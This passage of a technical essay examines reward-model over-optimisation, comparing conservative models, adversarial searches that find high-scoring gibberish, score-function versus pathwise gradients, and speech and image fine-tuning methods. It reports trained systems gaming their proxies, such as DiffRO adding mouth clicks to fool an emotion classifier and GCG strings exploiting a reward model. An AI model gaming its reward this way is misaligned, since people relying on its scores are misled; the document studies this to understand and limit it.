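The first term fits the data $\mathcal{D}$. In the second, $\mu$ is the distribution of designs that ascent reached, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the average prediction on real designs keeps the model from underestimating everything. In the straight-line example above, the second term would make the line less steep, because it lowers predictions to the right of the data relative to predictions within it.

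The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where training has corrected the model. If $\alpha$ is large enough and certain assumptions hold, such as a limit on how fast the true function changes, the model provably doesn't overestimate, on average, the designs the search finds.

*Design-Bench* (2022), a benchmark from the same Berkeley laboratory, compares COMs with plain gradient ascent and REINFORCE on eight tasks. REINFORCE, the basic score-function method, trains a probability distribution over designs using only the fitted model's scores. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the table gives the best design's true score on a normalised scale, averaged over eight runs.

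| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | REINFORCE | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.266 | 0.944 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.562 | 0.949 |
| Controller for the Hopper robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | −0.020 | 2.056 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.481 | 0.439 |
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
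| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | −1.895 | 0.459 |

On the Ant task, plain ascent started from the 128 best designs in the data, and its best result scored about half as much as the best starting design. COMs did far better on both Ant and the Hopper controller. Plain ascent clearly beat COMs on the superconductor task, but the "true" score there comes from another fitted model, a random forest, whereas the robot scores come from simulation.

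REINFORCE never uses the fitted model's derivative, yet it did worse than plain ascent on seven of the eight tasks and about the same on the eighth. Avoiding the derivative therefore gave no protection in these tests. REINFORCE had no penalty for moving away from the data, so the comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning as RLHF uses it.

Taking the best of 128 designs also makes every method look better than it is, because choosing that design requires the true score. Trabucco and colleagues report median scores of 0.134 on Ant and 0.092 on Hopper for plain ascent, compared with 0.519 and 0.375 for COMs. The COMs medians were still below the best designs already in the data, so the conservative model did more to limit the damage than to reliably produce improvements.

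The number of steps matters too. In the same experiments, plain ascent could do well after a carefully chosen number of steps, but its designs soon got worse with further steps. As in the straight-line example, the fitted model's score doesn't show when to stop. COMs' results were much less sensitive to the number of steps.

Later researchers have tried to make the fitted model more reliable in general. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that COMs corrects the model only where a short ascent leads, a small part of the unfamiliar space. Its method, IGNITE, penalises the length of the gradient of the model's average prediction with respect to its weights. The idea is that if small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions, and some nearby setting of the weights matches the true function, then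 the current predictions can't be far wrong. IGNITE doesn't directly limit the gradient with respect to the design, which is the one ascent follows.

IGNITE made little difference to plain gradient ascent or COMs. It raised plain ascent's score on Ant from 0.303 to 0.320, which is less than the variation between runs, while COMs without it scored 0.897. Adding it to COMs changed the scores by between −0.007 and +0.004. Dao and colleagues left the Hopper and superconductor tasks out of their main tests because they considered the scoring too noisy, so those tests omit COMs' largest win and its clearest loss.

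Another proposal is to train the model to rank designs rather than predict their values. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows why accurate predictions may not be enough. Suppose every near-optimal design beats every worse one by at least $\gamma$. Then the probability that the model misranks such a pair is at most $4/\gamma^2$ times the sum of its mean squared errors on the two groups. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the errors sum to only 0.001, this bound is still 40%.

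Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, so they already have whatever advantage ranking brings. But the corresponding bound for ranking includes a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for finding the best design, and more data of the same kind doesn't shrink that term. Lyu and colleagues also find that when the best designs lie too far from the data, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. Language model developers are better placed than these engineers because they can show new responses to annotators.

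### What reward models score highest

Researchers used gradient ascent on the inputs of image classifiers long before anyone proposed it for reward models. Starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in "dog" usually produces a fooling image, which the classifier labels "dog" with near certainty but in which people see no dog. Feature visualisation uses the same kind of ascent to study what a network responds to, and it generally needs extra constraints, such as a penalty on fine-grained noise, before people can recognise anything in the images. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so the optimised result is still an image, whereas an optimised embedding may not correspond to any text.

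When responses are very short, a program can find the highest-scoring ones without any gradient by trying them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000. "LOVE" scored highest on a two-billion-parameter model, with variants of "wonder" and "hope" close behind, and "freedom" scored highest on a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer.

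The searches also found clear faults. The reward models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even as answers to a positive question. In a related test, the reward models ranked more than 7,000 concepts that website visitors had also ranked by choosing between pairs. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling alone. Christian and colleagues suspect the low scores are a side effect of training for harmlessness, in which such words appear mostly in responses that annotators rejected. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their gold reward model, ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" above every other concept.

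There are too many longer responses to check one by one, so the researchers applied GCG to the two-billion-parameter model. As an answer to the same one-word question, "LOVE" scored 4.56 by itself and 9.05 with asterisks marking it as bold. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means an annotator would choose the bold version about 99% of the time.

Without the one-word limit, a search that began with a row of x's ended with "Ultimate answer & undervalued: authentic Love. Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" (some asterisks omitted), which scored 9.68. A search that began with three sensible sentences about the question being subjective also ended in ungrammatical text, which scored 9.34. As a response to a request for the worst thing ever, a string that starts with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!" scored 7.52.

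GCG uses only real tokens, so gaps between embeddings can't explain these results. The reward model gives high scores to bad text that someone could type. The searches covered one small model and a few prompts, and the researchers presented them as a proof of concept.

### Producing answers and finding errors

There is little reason to use gradient ascent on the reward model to produce final answers. Nothing in the procedure keeps the output readable, and the available searches of reward models ended in broken sentences. Branwen's imitation step would avoid a new search for every prompt, but the new model would learn whatever the searches had found, including the nonsense, unless people removed it first.

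Conservative training helps, though the engineering results suggest it does so largely by keeping the search close to known designs. Best-of-n sampling gets a similar benefit more simply, because every candidate comes from a language model that already writes readable text. Developers could also add the language model's own probabilities to the objective, as PPLM does, which in effect brings back a reference policy.

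The proposal is more convincing as a way to find the reward model's errors, because high-scoring nonsense is then the desired result. Searches can run in parallel from different starting points, as Branwen wanted, and annotators can judge the results because they are real tokens. The two searches for the best thing ever ended in different strings, which fits his prediction, but two searches are far too few to confirm it. Christian and colleagues didn't compare GCG with PPO or retrain the reward model on what they found.

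The errors that ascent finds may also differ from the ones that matter in training. Suppose the reference policy considers each token in a 20-token string no more likely than a random pick from a vocabulary of 50,000. A policy that produced this string half the time would have a KL divergence of at least 107 nats. To stay within the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed, it would have to produce the string less than 5% of the time, and in practice it would almost certainly never sample it. Labelling such a string therefore does little to protect a policy trained with a KL penalty from the reward model's errors.

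By contrast, the penalty for continuing a tune that repeats one note is small, because after a few repetitions a language model already gives another a high probability. That may be why restoring the penalty didn't fix Branwen's runs. A search that favours text that is likely under the reference policy, as well as text the reward model scores highly, would find errors closer to those a policy could reach.

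## Two ways to train the policy: scoring samples or differentiating through the reward model

Gradient ascent on a single response changes that response but not the policy's weights. To train the policy, developers need the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to those weights. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so they estimate it from samples. They can use only the reward model's scores for those samples, or they can differentiate through the reward model.

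### The score-function gradient

For one prompt, the expected proxy reward $J$ is the sum of each response's probability times its score. The reward model's weights stay fixed, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum isn't yet an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can't estimate it by sampling them. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this turns the sum into such an average:

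$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program samples a response from the policy, scores it with the reward model, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability. Next-token training uses the same gradient, so each update trains the policy to imitate the sampled response, with a strength that depends on the score. Statisticians call this gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's score.

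In the earlier example, two equally likely responses, A and B, have rewards of 1 and 0. The exact derivative of $J$ with respect to A's raw output, or logit, is 0.25. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the same logit is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A sample of A therefore gives an estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a sample of B gives 0 × −0.5 = 0. These estimates average to the correct value of 0.25, but each is off by 0.25.

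### Baselines and clipping

The noise can be far worse. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the scores, so a reward model could also score A at 101 and B at 100. The two estimates would then be 50.5 and −50. They would still average 0.25, but reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 250,000 samples.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This doesn't change the average, because probabilities always sum to 1:

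$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so the noise disappears. In text, the baseline only reduces the noise. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the same reward multiplies every term, so good and bad words in one response get the same weight.

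Algorithms differ in how they choose the baseline. A simple version of REINFORCE uses a running average of recent rewards, while PPO trains another network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular newer algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the rest.

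PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. For each token, the program computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

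$\epsilon$ is commonly set to 0.2. A token with a positive advantage then stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Updates for other tokens can still push a token's probability past these limits, because the same weights determine every token's probability.

Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so it limits the size of each step but not the total divergence. If a token's probability rises by 20% per batch, it goes from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 batches without crossing the clipping limit. Clipping didn't stop the 2019 sentiment policy from producing gibberish. The KL penalty, by contrast, always compares the policy with the same reference policy.

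### The pathwise gradient

The alternative is to write each sample as a differentiable function of the weights and some random noise $\xi$ that doesn't depend on them, $y = g(\theta, \xi)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{\partial r_\phi}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The first factor is the reward model's derivative with respect to its input. The second shows how the sample moves when the weights change.

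Suppose a policy outputs a number, $y = \theta + \xi$, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise, and the reward is $-(y-3)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the true gradient is 6. Single pathwise estimates average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Score-function estimates also average 6, but their standard deviation is 14.9, or 9.1 if the average reward is subtracted as a baseline. Matching the pathwise precision would take about 55 times as many samples without the baseline and about 20 times as many with it.

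This advantage depends on a smooth reward. Adding the earlier ripple, $0.01 \sin(1000y)$, raises the pathwise standard deviation from 2 to 7.3, and a ripple ten times finer raises it to 71. The score-function estimates hardly change because they don't use the slope. Nel argues that pathwise estimates have lower variance for text as well, but assumes a smooth reward.

Text poses a more basic problem, because each token is a discrete choice from a list. The Gumbel-max trick can still separate the noise from the model's weights. For each token in the list, a program draws a number $G_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i)$, with $U_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to the token's logit $\ell_i$. It then picks the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

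But with the noise fixed, a small change in the policy's parameters either leaves the winner the same or switches it, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. In the example with A and B, every pathwise estimate would be 0 although the true gradient is 0.25, because the expected reward changes only through rare switches between the two responses.

### Softening the choice of token

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the winner with a weighted mixture of all the tokens:

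$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i + G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + G_j)/\tau}}$$

The policy and the reward model receive the average of the token embeddings under these weights, and this average varies smoothly with the logits. Nearly all the weight goes to one token when the temperature $\tau$ is low, and the weight spreads out as $\tau$ rises.

The table compares single estimates of the gradient for A and B. It assumes the reward model scores a mixture in exact proportion to A's share, the most favourable case for the relaxation.

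| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score function, baseline of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 2$ | 0.107 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.248 | 0.60 |

High temperatures give steady estimates that are too small, while low ones give nearly correct averages with a lot of noise.

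The gradient can point in the wrong direction if the reward model scores mixtures of tokens badly. The earlier example $r(e) = e + 27e(1-e)^2$ scores the two tokens correctly, at 0 and 1, but gives its highest score to a mixture that is mostly the worse token. With B at 0, A at 1 and a temperature of 1, the average Gumbel-softmax gradient is −0.28, so training would make the worse token more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the average is 0.23, which has the correct sign.

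The straight-through estimator keeps real tokens when computing the score and uses the mixture only when computing the gradient:

$$y_{\text{ST}} = y_{\text{hard}} + w - \mathrm{sg}(w)$$

Here $y_{\text{hard}}$ puts all the weight on the winning token, and $\mathrm{sg}$ makes its argument a constant during differentiation. The last two terms cancel in value, so the reward model processes ordinary text, but the derivative passes through $w$.

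The gradient still uses only the reward model's slope at that text, not its score, and the slope can be badly wrong even at real tokens. In the same example, the slope is 28 at the worse token and 1 at the better one. At a temperature of 1, the average straight-through gradient is 2.4, which has the right sign but is about ten times the correct value of 0.25. Lowering the temperature moves the average towards 3.6 rather than towards the correct value.

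### GRADE

Nel tested both relaxations on text. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, which had to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone, using at most 64 tokens. The reward model was a sentiment classifier built on the same model and trained on 5,000 reviews. Each method ran for 250 steps with 16 responses per step and a KL weight of 0.1. The test prompts came from 25,000 other reviews.

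| Method | Test reward | Gradient standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE, Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |

The straight-through version clearly scored highest. Its gradients had a standard deviation less than one-fourteenth of REINFORCE's, although the paper's results table labels these figures as variance. The standard deviation depends on the overall size of the gradient, which AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels out. A smaller standard deviation therefore doesn't show that the gradient estimate was more accurate.

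The plain Gumbel-softmax version had exploding gradients. Its temperature was scheduled to fall from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250 steps, when it was still about 1.8. The policy and the reward model therefore received heavily blended tokens throughout training.

The reward in the table is the trained classifier's score on new prompts. Nel did not ask people to judge the reviews or check them with a second classifier, so the experiment has no measure of true reward. The result shows only that the straight-through gradient raised the proxy reward faster.

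The straight-through policy also moved much further from the reference policy, reaching a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while the REINFORCE policy stayed near zero. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for the larger divergence would be 1.0 to 1.2. If the reported divergence is the quantity in the training objective, the straight-through policy ended with a penalised reward of about −0.2 to −0.4, compared with roughly 0.6 for REINFORCE, so REINFORCE would have done better on the objective both methods had to maximise.

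Nel's small batches also favoured a low-noise gradient: they held 16 samples, while Ziegler's team used 512 for PPO. The straight-through run took about two hours and REINFORCE about one, so REINFORCE could have taken about twice as many steps in equal computing time. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they give little evidence of how much a repeat run would differ.

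### Evidence from speech

Speech researchers have taken the pathwise method further. Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 contains a language model that turns text into speech tokens, which other networks then convert into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced DiffRO, which trains this language model by passing gradients through a Gumbel-softmax. Its main reward is the log-probability that a speech recogniser gives to the intended text when it takes the tokens directly as input.

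DiffRO cut the word error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. Other recognisers measured these errors from the finished audio, so the gains did not depend on the reward model's scores. On a version of CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned for particular speakers, DiffRO also beat Direct Preference Optimization, with error rates of 1.09% versus 1.27% in Chinese and 2.57% versus 3.28% in English.

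In a test of audio quality, however, the reward model's rating changed far more than the sound did. The researchers trained the language model to produce speech that the reward model would rate 2 out of 5. The reward model's rating, based on the tokens, fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate program's rating of the actual audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The language model had learned to produce noisy tokens, and the later networks removed the noise.

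Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared DiffRO with GRPO on CosyVoice 2 in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*. Both methods used a reward for correct recognition and a KL weight of 0.1. They also measured how closely the voice matched the intended speaker, which was not part of the reward.

| Training | Chinese errors (%) | Chinese similarity | English errors (%) | English similarity |
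|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 77.64 | 6.074 | 70.87 |
| GRPO | 3.710 | 77.26 | 5.974 | 70.26 |
| DiffRO | 3.418 | 77.00 | 5.690 | 70.01 |
| Both, with filter | 3.381 | 76.73 | 5.401 | 69.97 |
| Both, with filter and duration rule | 3.330 | 77.37 | 5.279 | 70.41 |

DiffRO reduced errors more than GRPO did, but it also reduced similarity to the speaker's voice more. For each point of similarity lost, DiffRO removed 1.3 points of error in Chinese and 0.4 in English, while GRPO removed 1.5 and 0.2. Neither method had the better ratio in both languages, so DiffRO's larger loss of similarity may just reflect more optimisation. GRPO was less stable, and its results deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps.

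Simply adding GRPO and DiffRO together made English errors worse than with no training. Some sampled responses repeated tokens and never stopped, and following the reward model's derivative on those responses did harm. A filter therefore applies DiffRO only to responses with an above-average GRPO reward. A duration rule also penalises responses whose length differs from the group's median, because speech models tend to slow down during training, which raises their score from the recogniser.

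*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses DiffRO in a larger speech system with a KL penalty. It computes the divergence at each position from the probabilities of all possible tokens, whereas many RLHF programs use only the sampled token. A pathwise gradient and a KL penalty can therefore be used together without difficulty.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that on a harder task, emotional speech, DiffRO exploited an emotion classifier by adding mouth clicks and harsh consonants. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated its speech 3.65 out of 5 for emotion, up from 3.52 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example recordings. They rated DiffRO lower for naturalness, 3.61 compared with 3.72, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the decline is uncertain.

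Wang and colleagues blame the "powerful analytical gradient" for amplifying the reward model's flaws. They didn't compare it with a score-function method, so they can't separate the effect of the gradient from that of the classifier. When they made the classifier more robust and kept the pathwise gradient, the emotion score rose to 3.78 and the naturalness score to 3.81, which suggests much of the problem lay in the classifier.

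### Scores and slopes

A score-function method gets one number from the reward model for each response, while a pathwise method gets a derivative for every component of the input. The extra information can speed up training if the derivatives reflect real differences between responses, but there is less evidence that the derivatives are accurate than that the scores are.

Many rewards have no derivative with respect to the text, including the results of running a model's code against tests, a software tool's report of whether a task succeeded, a person's rating, and the duration rule in the speech experiments. Even a neural reward model is unsuitable for GRADE if its vocabulary differs from the policy's, because the mixture weights would refer to different tokens.

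Developers who train on checkable problems therefore need the score-function gradient anyway, and can use the same algorithm with a reward model. They still need it when the model reasons with soft tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel-softmax mixtures in a model's reasoning but trains the model on verifiable rewards with a policy gradient.

Unlike a method that differentiates through the reward model, a score-function method has to sample a response that the reward model misjudges before it can reinforce that response. If the response has a probability of one in a million and each batch contains 512 responses, it will appear about once in 2,000 batches.

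A pathwise gradient can favour a token that the policy has not sampled, because the slope gives an estimated gain for every token in the mixture. The push on each token is proportional to its weight, so unlikely tokens still have little influence at low temperatures. But at a temperature of 2, a token 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token gets 1/100 of that token's weight, before noise is added. Pathwise training might therefore reach unusual text sooner, although Nel's program kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position.

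### Does sampling keep the policy close to its start?

Both gradients estimate the slope of the same function, the expected proxy reward. Without a constraint, that function is highest when the policy always produces the response that the reward model scores highest, so both methods have the same optimum. A biased relaxation may miss it, but the bias doesn't tend to move the policy toward what people want. The score-function gradient could still be safer if it kept the policy closer to its starting point during training.

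Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer the best-known evidence for such an effect in *RL's Razor*. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robotics task. Some runs used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and others used supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier ability.

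The divergence between the original and trained policies on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. The researchers compared four training methods to find the cause. The two that learned from the current policy's samples stayed closer to the original policy than the two that used fixed outside data, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

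Their theorem shows why this can happen when rewards are only 1 or 0. Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer A probability 0.6 and the correct answers B and C probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding A and rescaling gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. This is the closest always-correct policy to the original, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. Supervised training on C alone would end 2.30 nats away.

In the proof, training consists of repeated reweighting of this kind. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits would raise B faster than C, so training would end between 0.92 and 1.20 nats.

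A learned reward model usually gives any two responses at least slightly different scores. B and C would then no longer be equally good, and the only optimal policy would always produce the top-scoring response. With only one optimal policy, being the closest one doesn't guarantee that it is close. If the top response were the improbable 20-token string from the earlier example, that policy would be 216 nats away. Sampling might delay finding that string, but the theorem doesn't imply that training would stop before reaching it.

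Later work mostly supports the finding about sampling. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters, also with rewards of 1 or 0. Supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on them by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 60.4 points and slightly improved its average on the other tasks.

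Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, and supervised training on fresh samples from the policy at each epoch also greatly reduced forgetting. But they found that KL divergence didn't always predict forgetting. In a simplified model with one cluster of behaviour, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than supervised training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a favourable result for a mixture of old and new behaviour, but its target distribution already includes the old behaviour.

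Longer training on varied tasks weakens the protection against forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on five tasks in turn. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when measured right after training on each task to 48.5% at the end. With a KL penalty it fell from 58.7% to 52.2%, and with supervised fine-tuning from 62.8% to 40.3%. The penalty applied only to prompts from the current task, so it did not directly restrain changes in the model's behavior on earlier tasks.

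Training a policy on its own samples doesn't guarantee a small change to the policy either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses self-distillation, in which a model generates responses and learns from a teacher's more detailed targets. The teacher's distribution can be further from the original policy than is necessary to reach the same success rate, because it also changes the relative probabilities of the successful responses, such as B and C, and of the unsuccessful ones.

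None of these comparisons included a pathwise gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to sampling from the current policy, but GRADE and DiffRO also generate text or speech from the current policy at every step. Nel's straight-through policy still moved 10 to 12 nats, perhaps because it also learned faster. A fair test would compare the two gradients at the same KL divergence. This is easier with image generators because their output is continuous.

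## Image generators, where both ways can be compared

In text, every choice of a token interrupts the reward model's derivative. Image generators make no such choices. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over 50 steps. With $x_T$ for the initial noise, $x_0$ for the finished image and $c$ for the prompt, a typical step is

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t\, \epsilon_t$$

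At each step, the network computes $\mu_\theta$, a slightly cleaner version of the image, and the program adds fresh noise $\epsilon_t$ with strength $\sigma_t$. Some samplers set $\sigma_t$ to zero, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise $x_T$. A small change in the weights slightly changes each step and therefore the finished image. Backpropagation can carry the derivative of the image's score back through the steps without replacing discrete choices with a continuous approximation.

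Flow-matching models, a newer design, learn a velocity that carries noise along a smooth path to an image. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training them either by differentiating through this path or by approximating a policy gradient.

At each step of a diffusion model, both estimates multiply the derivative of $\mu_\theta$ with respect to the weights by a vector as large as the image:

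$$\text{score function: } r_\phi(x_0, c)\,\frac{\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t} \qquad\qquad \text{pathwise: } \frac{\partial r_\phi(x_0, c)}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

The score-function estimate reinforces the random noise the program added, in proportion to the final score, while the pathwise estimate gives the direction that would raise the score. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, represents an image internally with 16,384 numbers, so 50 steps involve about 800,000 random numbers, all of which the score-function estimate reinforces according to a single score.

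### Differentiating through the steps

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a pathwise method called DRaFT. The plain version generates an image in 50 steps, scores it and backpropagates through all 50 steps. To save memory, it freezes the original network and trains only LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters.

A variant, DRaFT-K, backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV backpropagates through only one step, but it also makes two noisy copies of the finished image, denoises each and combines the gradients, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

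ReFL, an earlier method, stops sampling at a random point in the last 20 steps, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction. The gradient passes only through that jump. AlignProp appeared at about the same time as DRaFT and also backpropagates the reward through the sampling steps. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls the two methods similar and uses AlignProp's code to reproduce DRaFT.

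Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images, and measured the average HPSv2 score on new prompts.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Using the complete gradient, through every step, worked worst. Gradients explode as they pass back through more steps, and limiting their size closed only part of the gap. The gradient through the last step is nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps, so the methods that worked best follow only a rough approximation of the slope of the expected reward. Training on the last step still changes the whole process, because every step uses the same weights.

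### Using only the scores

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action. Computing the probability of a finished image is impractical, but each step draws from a normal distribution, whose log-probability is easy to compute. DDPO samples all the steps, scores the finished image and multiplies the gradient of each step's log-probability by that score. It also uses PPO's clipping.

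DPOK, developed at the same time as DDPO, combines a policy gradient with a KL penalty. Black and colleagues write that DPOK used a single reward model of human preferences and mostly trained a separate image model for each prompt, whereas DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

Flow-matching models pose an extra problem for reinforcement learning because their path from noise to image is deterministic. To apply GRPO, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and adjusts the velocity in a way that leaves the distribution of partly finished images at each step unchanged. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images. Generating training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

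The added noise also makes the KL divergence easy to calculate. Each step is a normal distribution with the same variance under both models, so the divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that when every update uses fresh samples from the current policy, clipping has no effect. The KL penalty is then the only term that restrains the policy.

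### Speed and reward

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network trained on 176,000 human ratings, which rates images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. DDPO reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. That figure comes from corrected results that DDPO's developers supplied after finding a bug in their reward code. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, and DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

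These comparisons cover only the proxy reward and how quickly each method reached it. The researchers didn't match the models for KL divergence or measure image quality at equal reward.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 across a range of aesthetic scores, with a target of 8.0. They used other reward models to check whether the images still matched their prompts. DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompts much less closely. DDPO didn't reach 8.0 in the same running time as the researchers' own method, and its images quickly lost variety even at lower scores.

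### What over-optimised images look like

Both kinds of gradient led to similar images when researchers rewarded images that compress well or badly. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as the reward, while Clark and colleagues used a differentiable version of JPEG and measured how much compression altered the image. Under either method, rewarding easy compression removed backgrounds and detail. Rewarding difficult compression filled the images with fine, high-contrast texture, and one octopus generated with DRaFT had more than eight arms.

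With the aesthetic predictor, DDPO turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. DRaFT at first improved the images, then converged on nearly identical ones. In Kang and colleagues' run of DRaFT, the animals eventually dissolved into abstract textures with similar backgrounds. The predictor doesn't take the prompt into account, so it doesn't penalise an image for lacking the frog that the prompt asked for.

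Reward models that do use the prompt have other weaknesses. Training on HPSv2 with DRaFT made images more colourful and less like photographs, and sometimes added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train on PickScore, another model of human preferences, without a KL penalty, the generator converged on a single style and produced almost the same image from different starting noise. Reinforcement learning can therefore also cause collapse to a narrow range of images, even though it does not follow the reward model's derivative.

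Optimising a generator can preserve more of an image than optimising the image's pixels directly. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to produce images of mice that a classifier would label as cats. The mice mostly kept their shape but acquired catlike textures, whereas gradient ascent on the pixels usually produces a fooling image.

### Restraining a pathwise method

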